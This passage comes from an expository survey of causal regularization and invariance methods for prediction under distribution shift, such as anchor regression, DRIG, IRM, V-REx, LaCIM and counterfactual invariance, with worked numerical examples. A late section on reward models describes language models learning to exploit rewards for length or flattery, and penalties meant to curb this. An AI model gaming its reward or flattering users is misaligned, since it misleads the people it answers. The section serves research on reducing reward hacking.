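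Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out when causal learning needs a larger ridge penalty than ordinary prediction, for models in which the numbers of inputs and examples grow together. The answer depends on a measure of confounding strength, which for a single input is the share of the ordinary slope that comes from confounding. In the shop it is 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71. They found three cases:

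- **Between 0 and 1.** The best penalty for causal learning is larger than the best penalty for prediction, and it grows with the confounding strength. Random mixing leads here when there are many inputs, which confirms a conjecture of Janzing's.
- **Below 0.** Confounding hides part of the effect, and the best penalty is smaller than for prediction. It can even be negative. If 40% of the shop's summer customers and 60% of its winter customers bought ice cream, the ordinary slope would be 0.08, and shrinking it would move it further from 0.2.
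- **1 or more.** The best penalty is infinite, so every coefficient should be zero. The shop with reversed seasons is an example, since its slope of −0.28 has the wrong sign.

Stronger shrinkage therefore helps when confounding exaggerates effects, which data from a single environment cannot establish.

### A worked case with two environments

A second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Consider the model

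X = C + A + N_X

Y = X + C + N_Y

in which C is the hidden context, A is an outside influence on the input, and N_X and N_Y are noise. All four are independent with mean zero and variance 1, except that A has variance 0 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The causal slope is 1.

In an environment where A has variance t, Var(X) = t + 2 and Cov(X, Y) = t + 3, so the best slope is (t + 3)/(t + 2). This is 3/2 and 5/4 in the two training environments, and 4/3 in data pooled equally from both. As the variance of A increases, X predicts C less well and the best slope approaches 1.

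A predictor with slope b has the expected squared error

(2 − b)² + (t + 1)(1 − b)² + 1

This is (t + 1)/9 + 13/9 for the pooled slope and a constant 2 for the causal slope. The causal slope is therefore better only when t exceeds 4, twice the largest variance seen in training.

There is no need to choose between these extremes. The slopes

b = (4 + γ)/(3 + γ)

run from 4/3 at γ = 0 towards 1 as γ grows. Each is the best slope for an environment with t = 1 + γ. Because the error never falls as t rises, the same slope also minimizes the largest error over all environments with t up to 1 + γ.

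| Variance of A in the new environment | Pooled slope, 4/3 | γ = 3, slope 7/6 | Causal slope, 1 | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 3.78 | 2.28 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

The intermediate slope beats both extremes for every t between 2 and 10.

### Anchor regression

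Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, obtain such a path with the help of an anchor, a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences. Laboratory batches and time periods are typical anchors. Their method splits the residual Y − bᵀX into the part that a linear function of the anchor predicts and the remainder, and minimizes

E[remainder²] + κ E[anchor part²]

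They call the weight γ, but we write κ because their scale starts at a different point. Ordinary least squares corresponds to κ = 1. At κ = 0 the method adjusts for the anchor as if it were a confounder. As κ grows, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation in X that the anchor produces.

Their main theorem states that, in a linear causal model, this penalized loss equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the system, and their squared size is at most κ times that of the shifts in the training data. The guarantee holds even if the anchor directly influences the label or the hidden context, but the coefficients then no longer approach causal effects.

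If someone had recorded A in the worked case, anchor regression with κ = 1 + γ would give the slopes above. If the analyst has only environment labels and uses them as the anchor, the method has no effect, because A averages zero in both environments. Every predictor's average residual is therefore also zero in both, and the penalty vanishes.

Comparing the coefficients at the two ends of the path, κ = 0 and the limit of large κ, is a useful check for confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the two ends give the same coefficients, every κ between them does too. Under further conditions, including that the anchor acts on each input, those coefficients are causal effects and there is no hidden confounder. In the worked case with A as the anchor, the two ends give 3/2 and 1, so the check would reveal the confounding.

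### Using changes in variance

Kania and Wit (2022) introduced a method, also called causal regularization, that compares a disturbed environment with an undisturbed reference environment. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use the same comparison for any number of environments. Their method, DRIG, minimizes

lowest loss + κ (average loss − lowest loss)

where the average runs over the training environments and the lowest loss is that of the environment the predictor fits best. At κ = 1 this is the pooled loss. A larger κ penalizes predictors whose error grows when something disturbs the system. In the worked case the two environments' losses differ by 2(1 − b)², so the penalty pulls b towards 1, and DRIG gives the same slopes as before with κ = 1 + γ. It needs only the environment labels, because it responds to the change in the variance of X.

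DRIG's guarantee assumes a linear causal model with the same coefficients everywhere, and a reference environment whose disturbances are no larger in any direction than those elsewhere. Let S₀ be the matrix of expected squares and products of the disturbances in the reference environment, and S_e the same matrix in environment e. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst expected squared error over all new disturbances whose matrix is at most

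S₀ + κ × average of (S_e − S₀)

With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions, no matter how many variables the second environment disturbed. DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment disturbed all the variables.

Group-DRO, which minimizes the highest training loss, gives a slope of 5/4 in the worked case. It has no setting that accounts for a variance of A above 2.

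### Two arbitrary environments

A reference environment is often unavailable, since one hospital is not an undisturbed version of another. Berarducci and colleagues assume neither a reference environment nor the linear causal model. R₁(b) and R₂(b) denote the expected squared errors in the two environments. G₁ and G₂ denote the matrices of expected products of the inputs, and Z₁ and Z₂ the expected products of inputs and label. In the worked case, G is Var(X) and Z is Cov(X, Y).

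The difference R₁(b) − R₂(b) is a quadratic function whose curvature depends on G₁ − G₂. If one input varies more in the first environment and another varies more in the second, the difference curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Adding a large multiple of it to the training loss would then reward coefficients that run off to infinity. Berarducci and colleagues therefore keep the point b* where the difference is flat, which solves

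(G₁ − G₂) b* = Z₁ − Z₂

and turn every downward curve upwards by replacing the eigenvalues of G₁ − G₂ with their absolute values. With |G₁ − G₂| for the resulting matrix, the convexified risk difference is

D(b) = (b − b*)ᵀ |G₁ − G₂| (b − b*)

The estimator minimizes the average of the two errors plus (γ/2)D(b). Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

b_γ = (G₁ + G₂ + γ|G₁ − G₂|)⁻¹ (Z₁ + Z₂ + γ|G₁ − G₂| b*)

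In the worked case, environment 1 is the one with more variation, and G₁ = 4, G₂ = 2, Z₁ = 5 and Z₂ = 3. So b* = 1 and b_γ = (8 + 2γ)/(6 + 2γ) = (4 + γ)/(3 + γ).

The minimized quantity is also the exact worst-case expected squared error over a class of new environments. This error depends on a distribution only through the expected squares and products of X and Y. Berarducci and colleagues define the class by an upper limit on the matrix of these quantities. The limit is the training average plus γ/2 times a matrix built from the difference between the training environments. No member of the class can have a larger error than the limit implies, and a normal distribution at the limit has exactly that error. In the worked case with γ = 3, the worst error is 1.83, the value in the table for t = 4. The theorem requires very few assumptions because the definition of the class contains everything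 the proof needs. Whether a real new environment belongs to the class is an empirical question.

As γ grows, the estimator approaches b*, or the best-fitting solution if there are several. To see when this limit is causal, let β be the causal coefficients and r = Y − βᵀX the remaining error. Suppose that E[Xr] is the same vector c in both environments. Then Z₁ = G₁β + c and Z₂ = G₂β + c, and subtracting one from the other removes c:

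Z₁ − Z₂ = (G₁ − G₂)β

If G₁ − G₂ is invertible, b* must equal β. The vector c, which measures the confounding, can be nonzero as long as it is the same in both environments. In the worked case it is 1 in both. The published theorem also requires βᵀX to be the average of Y given its direct causes. This fails in the worked case because the hidden context influences both X and Y, but the derivation above does not use the condition.

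The limit is not causal if the second environment disturbs the label. In a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, a hidden context influences X₁ and Y, X₁ has an effect of 1 on Y, and Y has an effect of −1 on X₂. The second environment shifts all three recorded variables. The causal coefficients for predicting Y are (1, 0), but the estimated limit was (0.44, −0.92). X₂ responds to Y, so it reflects a shift in Y that X₁ does not. Relying on X₂ makes predictions more stable, although changing it would not change Y.

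### Tests on cells, patients and a light tunnel

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene activity in human retinal cells. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten smaller sets of cells, each with one of the ten genes altered. The test environments were cells with some other gene altered. As κ increased, DRIG's largest error across these environments fell, levelling off at a κ of around 5. Anchor regression's largest error was generally higher, and Group-DRO did worse than both. However, the 50 test environments were chosen from several hundred because regression fitted to the undisturbed cells had done worst in them, and this selection favours methods designed for large shifts.

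Berarducci and colleagues used the same data but tested on all 417 held-out environments. They trained on two environments, one with the 11,485 undisturbed cells and the other with 1,120 cells with an alteration to one of four predictor genes. Ordinary regression had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments. Most differences were small, and the regularized predictor's larger gains came in a minority of environments. With only 100 cells from each training environment, the regularized predictor had the lower error in 77% of the test environments.

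These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, because a method that optimizes for the worst case can do slightly worse in a typical environment. They also show that the guarantee is limited, since Berarducci and colleagues' approximate classification put only 198 of the 417 environments in the class that their chosen γ protected.

Shen and colleagues also predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients in Boston after training on 784 patients from four other groups of US hospitals. DRIG had a lower error than pooled regression, but anchor regression and Group-DRO did not. The data violated DRIG's assumption of a reference environment, so the method can work without it, although the test set had only 67 patients.

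Berarducci and colleagues could check causal claims in a light tunnel because the physics of the apparatus determines which variables affect which. They predicted the infrared reading of one sensor from 17 variables, five of which were direct causes. They fitted a model to each of the 1,378 pairs of 53 environments, with 1,000 measurements per environment. Cross-validation chose γ = 0, which is ordinary regression, for 521 pairs. For the rest, regularization barely changed the average number of direct causes detected by a significance test (3.19, against 3.23), but it reduced the average number of false detections among the other twelve variables from about 4.3 to 3.8. They report this reduction as highly significant, but each environment appears in 52 pairs, so their test overstates the amount of independent evidence.

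### Choosing γ without test data

In the worked case the best γ is t − 1, where t describes a future environment. Shen and colleagues recommend using domain knowledge to choose γ when no test data are available. Anchor regression has a more concrete rule, which is to set κ = 3.84 if the inputs, label and anchor are jointly normal. This minimizes the 95th percentile, across anchor values, of the expected squared error. The rule assumes that future anchor values come from the same distribution as past ones.

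Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, minimizing D(b) on held-out data rather than the prediction error. In the worked case D(b) equals 2/(3 + γ)², which falls steadily as γ rises. With unlimited data, minimizing it would always give the largest γ considered, even if the coming shift were mild. In two of their simulations the chosen γ was the largest they tried, 30. When they get a smaller value, it is because the data do not determine b* precisely. In the cell experiment the chosen γ fell from 1.93 to 0.28 when they used fewer cells, although the test environments were the same. An analyst with three or more training environments could instead leave out each in turn and measure the prediction error there, which at least tests the predictor on a real change.

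DRIG-A, a variant of DRIG, can use unlabelled inputs from the new environment to choose its weights so that the second moments they imply match those of the new data. In the worked case, if Var(X) is 6 in the new data, then t = 4 and the best slope is 7/6.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, use unlabelled inputs without any γ. They develop a Bayesian form of Generative Invariance, a method that estimates the causal coefficients and the confounding separately and then combines them for the new environment. In the worked case, the best slope in any environment is

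1 + 1/Var(X)

where the first 1 is the causal slope and the second is the covariance between X and the part of Y that X does not cause. The two training slopes, 3/2 and 5/4, are enough to recover both numbers, and a variance of 6 again gives 7/6. In general, Generative Invariance requires the environments' average inputs to span every direction of the input space. García Meixide and Ríos Insua object that anchor-type penalties leave estimates of causal effects biased even with unlimited data. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to estimate effects. For prediction the bias is deliberate, since 7/6 is a better slope than 1 when t is 4.

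These calculations all assume that the extra variance in X comes from A. If A has variance 1 and the context's variance rises from 1 to 4, Var(X) is also 6, but the best slope is 5/3. The slope of 7/6 then has an error of 3.83, compared with 3.00 for the pooled slope and 5.00 for the causal slope. Labelled examples distinguish the two situations, because Cov(X, Y) is 7 if the extra variance comes from A and 10 if it comes from the context. In the cell data, DRIG-A with a fairly small number of labelled test cells did better than every method that used only the training data.

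### Shifts in directions that never varied

A change in the context is one example of a shift absent from the training environments, and under that shift every increase in γ makes the predictions worse. A causal slope protects against changes to the input but not against changes to other causes of the label. In a simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues that shifted the hidden context, the causal slope had a larger error than both ordinary regression and anchor regression at every size of shift. Anchor regression with κ = 5 did slightly worse than ordinary regression under small shifts but better under medium and large ones. Its guarantee covers shifts in the context only if the anchor also moved the context in training.

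Regularization can also increase the risk from shifts in an input that A never disturbed. Suppose the worked case has a second input, X₂ = C + noise, which also has an effect of 1 on Y, and that A still disturbs only the first input. Pooled regression gives coefficients of 1.2 and 1.4. As γ grows, the coefficients approach 1.0 and 1.5. The penalty corrects the first coefficient but makes the predictor rely more on the second input for information about the context. If a new environment adds a disturbance of variance t to X₂, the error rises by 0.16t for pooled regression and by 0.25t for the regularized predictor.

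An analyst can detect this gap from the training data by checking G₁ − G₂ for eigenvalues near zero before trusting the guarantee. The matrix has a zero eigenvalue for any direction in which the inputs varied equally in both environments.

### Data augmentation as an intervention

If the training environments lack some kind of variation, an analyst can sometimes create it through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated photographs, with their labels unchanged. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, point out that if an alteration would not have changed the label, the augmented data look exactly like data from an experiment that altered the inputs. Augmentation can then reduce confounding as well as overfitting.

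Suppose X₁ and X₂ each equal a hidden context C plus noise, and Y = X₁ + C + noise, where C and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. X₂ has no effect on Y, but ordinary regression gives X₁ and X₂ coefficients of 4/3 and 1/3 because both carry information about C. Adding random noise of variance v to X₂ in the training data increases the expected squared loss by v times the square of X₂'s coefficient, which is a ridge penalty on X₂ alone. As v grows, the coefficients approach 3/2 and 0, and the mean squared difference between the predictions and the causal function X₁ falls from 0.67 to 0.5. This error falls by only a quarter because the added noise removes the reliance on X₂ but increases the bias in the coefficient of X₁.

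Akbar and colleagues also use the random settings of the augmentation, such as the angle of each rotation, as anchor regression uses an anchor. These settings influence the input and are independent of the context, as an instrumental variable must be. But they carry no information about the label, so instrumental-variable regression alone would have many solutions. They therefore minimize the instrumental-variable loss plus α times the ordinary loss. In the example, a very small α gives the coefficients 3/2 and 0, as unlimited added noise would. They show in theory and in simulations of a linear model that this combination can reduce confounding bias further than augmentation alone. They also report experiments on real data.

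The method depends on knowing which alterations leave the label unchanged and choosing ones that affect the confounded features. For example, rotating pictures of cats and dogs does not change which animal they show, but it reduces confounding only if the hidden context is associated with the picture's angle.

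## Learning neural representations that ignore the context

The penalties for linear models act on the coefficients of named inputs, such as genes or sensor readings. A single pixel of a photograph has no stable relation to the label, so a neural network must first compute features from the pixels. Any stability requirement must then apply to those features.

### Invariant risk minimization and risk variance

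Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys the evidence that this association varies. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments apart and looks for a representation Φ, computed from the input, for which a single classifier w is optimal in all of them:

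minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize R_e(w∘Φ) within each training environment e

R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. For squared loss and log loss, the constraint requires the average label at each value of Φ to be the same in every environment.

This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, which minimizes

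Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment e, and it is zero if neither would. The weight λ sets how much the derivative term counts.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx:

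Σ_e R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m)

The first term is again the training loss, and the second is the variance of the losses across the m environments. A large β favors more equal losses, even if the network becomes less accurate in the easiest environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then flipped the label for a random 25% of images. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only shape is therefore wrong 25% of the time in every environment. One that uses only colour is wrong 20% and 10% of the time in the training environments, but 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives accuracy percentages from the V-REx paper.

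| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group-DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM and V-REx came close to the result for grey images, which have no colour to rely on, but their settings had been tuned on the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with squared loss and random settings. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training, but the network that looked best on the training environments did worse in the test than a constant prediction.

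If noise differs between contexts, as when one hospital's images are blurrier than another's, V-REx can equalize the losses only by making predictions worse for the clear images. IRM allows the losses to differ. V-REx has the advantage when the distribution of inputs also changes. It clearly outperformed IRM on versions of the coloured digits with unbalanced classes, shapes or colours.

### Too few environments and a penalty with wrong solutions

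*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d others, the environmental features, have one that varies between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM needs more than d training environments to exclude the environmental ones. With d or fewer, some combination of environmental features usually satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the training loss.

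For example, suppose grass is twice as strong a cue as blue sky in one environment and half as strong in another. The sum of the two cues is then equally strong in both, so a classifier can use it without violating the constraint. The classifier would fail in a third environment where both cues pointed the other way. Photographs may contain hundreds of such cues, but few data sets come from that many environments.

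For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and all features elsewhere. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a new environment far from the training data, it behaves like the ordinary predictor on almost every input. If the environmental associations reverse strongly enough there, it is nearly always wrong. The same construction defeats V-REx. The theorem shows that the penalties do not rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find it.

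Kamath and colleagues found a failure that more environments do not cure. They reduced the coloured digits to two cues, shape and colour, each pointing to a label of +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time and colour disagrees a fraction β of the time. Let a be the prediction when both cues point to +1, and b the prediction when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. The opposite inputs get −a and −b. For squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

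(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

Training on environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 leaves four solutions. One always predicts zero, and another is the correct invariant predictor, a = b = 0.8. The other two are a = 0.956, b = 0.294 and a = 0.294, b = 0.956. Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a solution that holds for two values of β holds for all of them, and adding more environments doesn't rule out any of the four.

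The predictor with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 is not invariant in the intended sense. At β = 0.2 the correct values are 0.946 and 0.385, so a is too high and b is too low. These errors cancel in the derivative, which depends on only one average per environment. This predictor has the lowest training loss of the four, so a large λ selects it. When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. In neural networks trained on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training rather than worse.

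Sampling error can also make exact IRM fail. In an example with three environments where exact IRM works, Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After that change, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly was one that output zero for every input. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

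### When the context affects the label directly

When the context is hidden, these methods may find no useful representation, even with unlimited data. Suppose the original ice-cream shop and the shop with reversed seasons are the two training environments. The only input is whether a customer buys ice cream, so a representation either keeps that information or discards it. If it keeps it, the T-shirt rate for ice-cream buyers is 0.84 in one shop and 0.36 in the other, which violates the constraint. IRM therefore discards the information and predicts 0.5 for everyone.

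V-REx gives the same answer. If a predictor outputs p₁ for ice-cream buyers and p₀ for other customers, its expected squared errors in the two shops differ by 0.48(p₁ − p₀), so they are equal only if p₁ = p₀. Ordinary training on the pooled records gives 0.6 and 0.4, which happen to be the interventional values because the opposite links cancel. These predictions have an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the constant. As before, the constant has the smaller worst-case error but ignores the causal effect of ice cream.

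If the second environment is instead the winter-only shop, even a constant prediction is not invariant, because the overall T-shirt rate is 0.5 in one shop and 0.12 in the other. Only two predictors then make the IRMv1 penalty zero: one predicts zero for everyone, and the other predicts about −0.01 for ice-cream buyers and 0.10 for other customers.

The linear example with two environments shows that the penalties can also lead to different slopes. The best slopes were 3/2 and 5/4, and the causal slope was 1. No nonzero slope is optimal in both environments, so a large IRMv1 penalty drives the slope to zero. The expected squared errors are then 6 and 8, whereas the causal slope has an error of 2 in both environments. At slope b, the two errors differ by 2(1 − b)², so the V-REx penalty is zero only at the causal slope. V-REx works here because the context adds the same amount to the causal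 predictor's error in both environments, unlike in the shop example.

The theory behind IRM does not cover a context that influences both the label and the features that cause it, because Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models assumes that the noise in the label is independent of those features. In their simulations, IRM still estimated the coefficients more accurately than ordinary regression, including in the settings with a hidden confounder. The inputs also included effects of the label, so IRM may have done better mainly because it relied less on those effects.

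### LaCIM: separating the latent causes

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, avoid the problem by assuming that the context has no direct influence on the label. In their model, LaCIM, an image comes from two groups of latent factors. One group, S, causes the label, as the shape of an animal does. The other, W, covers such things as background and lighting. The hidden context C influences both groups, which makes W associated with the label:

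S ← C → W, with S → Y and S → X ← W

Environments may differ in P(C) and in how the context influences S and W, but P(Y|S) and P(X|S, W) stay the same. In one example, a photographer who goes out on sunny mornings takes pictures of dogs on grass, and one who goes out on snowy evenings takes pictures of cats in snow.

The method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns latent factors by reconstructing its data, to fit the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training environments. For a new image, it searches for the values of the latent factors S and W that best explain the image, then predicts the label from S alone.

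The main theorem states when the data determine S and P(Y|S). Its most important conditions are:

- **Invertibility.** The image is a smooth, invertible function of S and W plus independent noise. The basic theorem also makes the label an invertible function of S plus noise, and an extension covers categorical labels.
- **Simple contexts.** The context has finitely many values. Given the context and the environment, S and W are independent and follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution.
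- **Diversity.** The matrix whose rows are the environments' distributions P(C) has full column rank, so there must be at least as many training environments as contexts. The distributions of S and W must also vary enough across contexts and environments.

Any two models that fit the data equally well then agree on S, except that the statistics describing it may be reordered or shifted, and neither model mixes W into S. An earlier version, *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020), gives the intuition that S affects both the image and the label, whereas W affects only the image.

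Sun and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method recovers S. They also report that on real data it predicted more accurately under shift than competing methods, and they found that S concentrated on meaningful regions of images.

The invertibility condition limits what the theory explains. If the image has no noise, S can be computed from X, so P(Y|X) equals P(Y|S) and is the same in every environment. Ordinary training then has the right target, and LaCIM can improve on it only where training examples are scarce. With noise, P(Y|X) can differ between environments, but S also cannot be determined exactly from X. In the shop example, the season must be part of S because it directly affects T-shirt sales, but it cannot be inferred with certainty from a single ice-cream purchase.

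### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues require the analyst to name and record an attribute Z that should not affect predictions, such as a review's sentiment when the task is to predict its helpfulness. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) is the same for every z. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should then not change the predicted helpfulness.

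Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written review, so we cannot enforce the definition directly. But a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only X*, the part of the input that Z does not influence. The causal diagram determines how X* must relate to Z in the data, as it did earlier for the shape and colour of digits.

- **The text causes the label, and Z and the label share a hidden cause.** The label is a collider between X* and Z, so predictions must be independent of Z over all examples.
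- **The label causes the text.** X* and Z are associated only through the label, so predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.

Independence given the label is also required when examples are selected based on Z and the label, provided that the association between the two is purely spurious. Training penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty compares predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1 over all examples, and the conditional penalty compares them within each label.

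Using the wrong penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that the label causes the text, that the text reveals the label perfectly, and that 70% of examples with Z = 0 and 30% of those with Z = 1 have a positive label. A perfect classifier satisfies the conditional requirement, but the marginal requirement forces a classifier to label the same share positive in both groups, which limits its accuracy to 80%.

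Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. They replaced "the" and "a" with altered spellings that carried information about Z, then switched the spellings and measured how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty, which was correct for these data, reduced the rate of changed predictions to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties reduced accuracy. In another test where the label caused the text, predictions were more sensitive to swapped adjectives with the marginal penalty than with no penalty.

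They also used a data set of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are associated with the label "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group of examples and slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.

A predictor can satisfy the independence condition without being counterfactually invariant, because its individual predictions can change while the distribution of its outputs stays the same. When the text causes the label and a hidden context affects both Z and the label, the guarantee for new environments also relies on Veitch and colleagues' assumption that X* and the context have additive effects on the label. If they interact, X* can relate differently to the label in each environment, as ice cream does in the shops example.

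The theory also assumes that X* is independent of Z in the data. If the shop recorded the season and used it as Z, a prediction based on ice cream would have to be the same for everyone to be independent of the season. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards too much information when X* and Z have a common cause.

### Reward models for language models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the usual preference model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). If the reward model has learned to reward length or flattery, the language model learns to produce longer or more flattering answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) closely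 links this kind of failure to misidentifying causes, and notes that averaging several reward models reduces but does not eliminate it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add an MMD penalty to the reward model's loss. To reduce the effect of length, they sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' score distributions. The marginal version of the penalty uses all answers together, and the conditional version treats preferred and rejected answers separately. They tested both on Llama-3 8B, which is small by current standards.

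| Measure after training | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 answers showed flattery (%) | 92.7 | 62.6 | 19.8 |
| Bias from mentions of price, Yelp reviews | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention acting (%) | 71.8 | 86.2 | 60.6 |
| Average discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

In the flattery test, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer with 80% probability, and otherwise before the rejected one. Because the label caused the phrase, the theory of Veitch and colleagues predicts that the conditional penalty should do better, and it did. Wang and colleagues' own diagram, in which the answer causes the preference, supports only the marginal penalty. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy for all three topics tested, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future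 work.

The flattery test is also limited because the user proposed the correct answer in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but it didn't test whether the penalty stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the trained models with the starting model. Both penalties balanced answer quality and length better than a direct deduction for length. Stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. But length can improve an answer, for example by allowing a necessary explanation, and a counterfactually invariant score cannot reflect this benefit.

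A more basic objection to calling these biases spurious is that they can be causes of the label. If people prefer an answer because it flatters them, an accurate estimate of how changing the answer affects the label would include the effect of flattery. Developers can reasonably decide not to reward a language model for flattery, but that decision does not follow from the causal structure of the data.

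The penalty also requires someone to name and measure each unwanted attribute. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) objects more generally that invariance penalties and data augmentation often depend on external annotations. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reduce this dependence with Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and produces pairs of answers that differ in one of them. Crome also trains on pairs that differ mainly in other ways, labelled as ties. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes, but the method relies on the language model's list of good qualities and its ability to change one without changing the others.

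*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens a wanted signal instead of removing unwanted ones. It measures how well an answer matches the prompt's intention by predicting the prompt from the answer, and uses this measure in the reward model's loss. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 3.6%. The model consistently gave higher scores to answers that stayed on topic. False or flattering answers can also stay on topic, so this measure alone would not detect either fault.

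## How these methods compare with ordinary training on real shifts

The papers introducing CaseQ, CaNet and Causal Fine-Tuning all reported gains over ordinary training, but the methods' developers chose the data, the competing methods and the settings. Comparisons by other researchers have mostly covered invariance penalties such as IRM and V-REx. These penalties have rarely beaten ordinary training on natural shifts, meaning differences between real hospitals, states or kinds of picture.

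### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020, new methods for out-of-distribution generalization were appearing every year, but their developers tested them on different data sets with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed to compare them on equal terms. Its seven image data sets are each divided into environments, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. The first experiments covered nine algorithms. According to the published version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), carefully implemented ordinary training had a higher average accuracy than the best earlier results, even when those were chosen separately for each data set.

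Every method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. DomainBed implements three rules, which choose settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments, on each training environment left out in turn, or on examples from the test environment. The last rule needs labels that are rarely available in practice, yet IRM's success on the coloured digits relied on it.

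The first rule has the opposite fault, because it never selects a predictor that loses some accuracy under training conditions but gains more elsewhere. In the ice-cream shop example, it always selects the ordinary predictor, which has the lowest error on held-out customers from the training shop.

Later results on DomainBed's data are similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracies for pictures of household objects in four styles. Ordinary training averaged 60.6%, V-REx 59.5% and IRM 58.0%. Two methods without a causal derivation scored higher. Mixup reached 61.7%, and CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments, reached 62.4%.

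*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) offers two reasons for these disappointing results. Many algorithms learn features that are invariant across the training environments but not in a new one. In other cases, the features become more invariant in all environments but less useful for classifying images from the new one.

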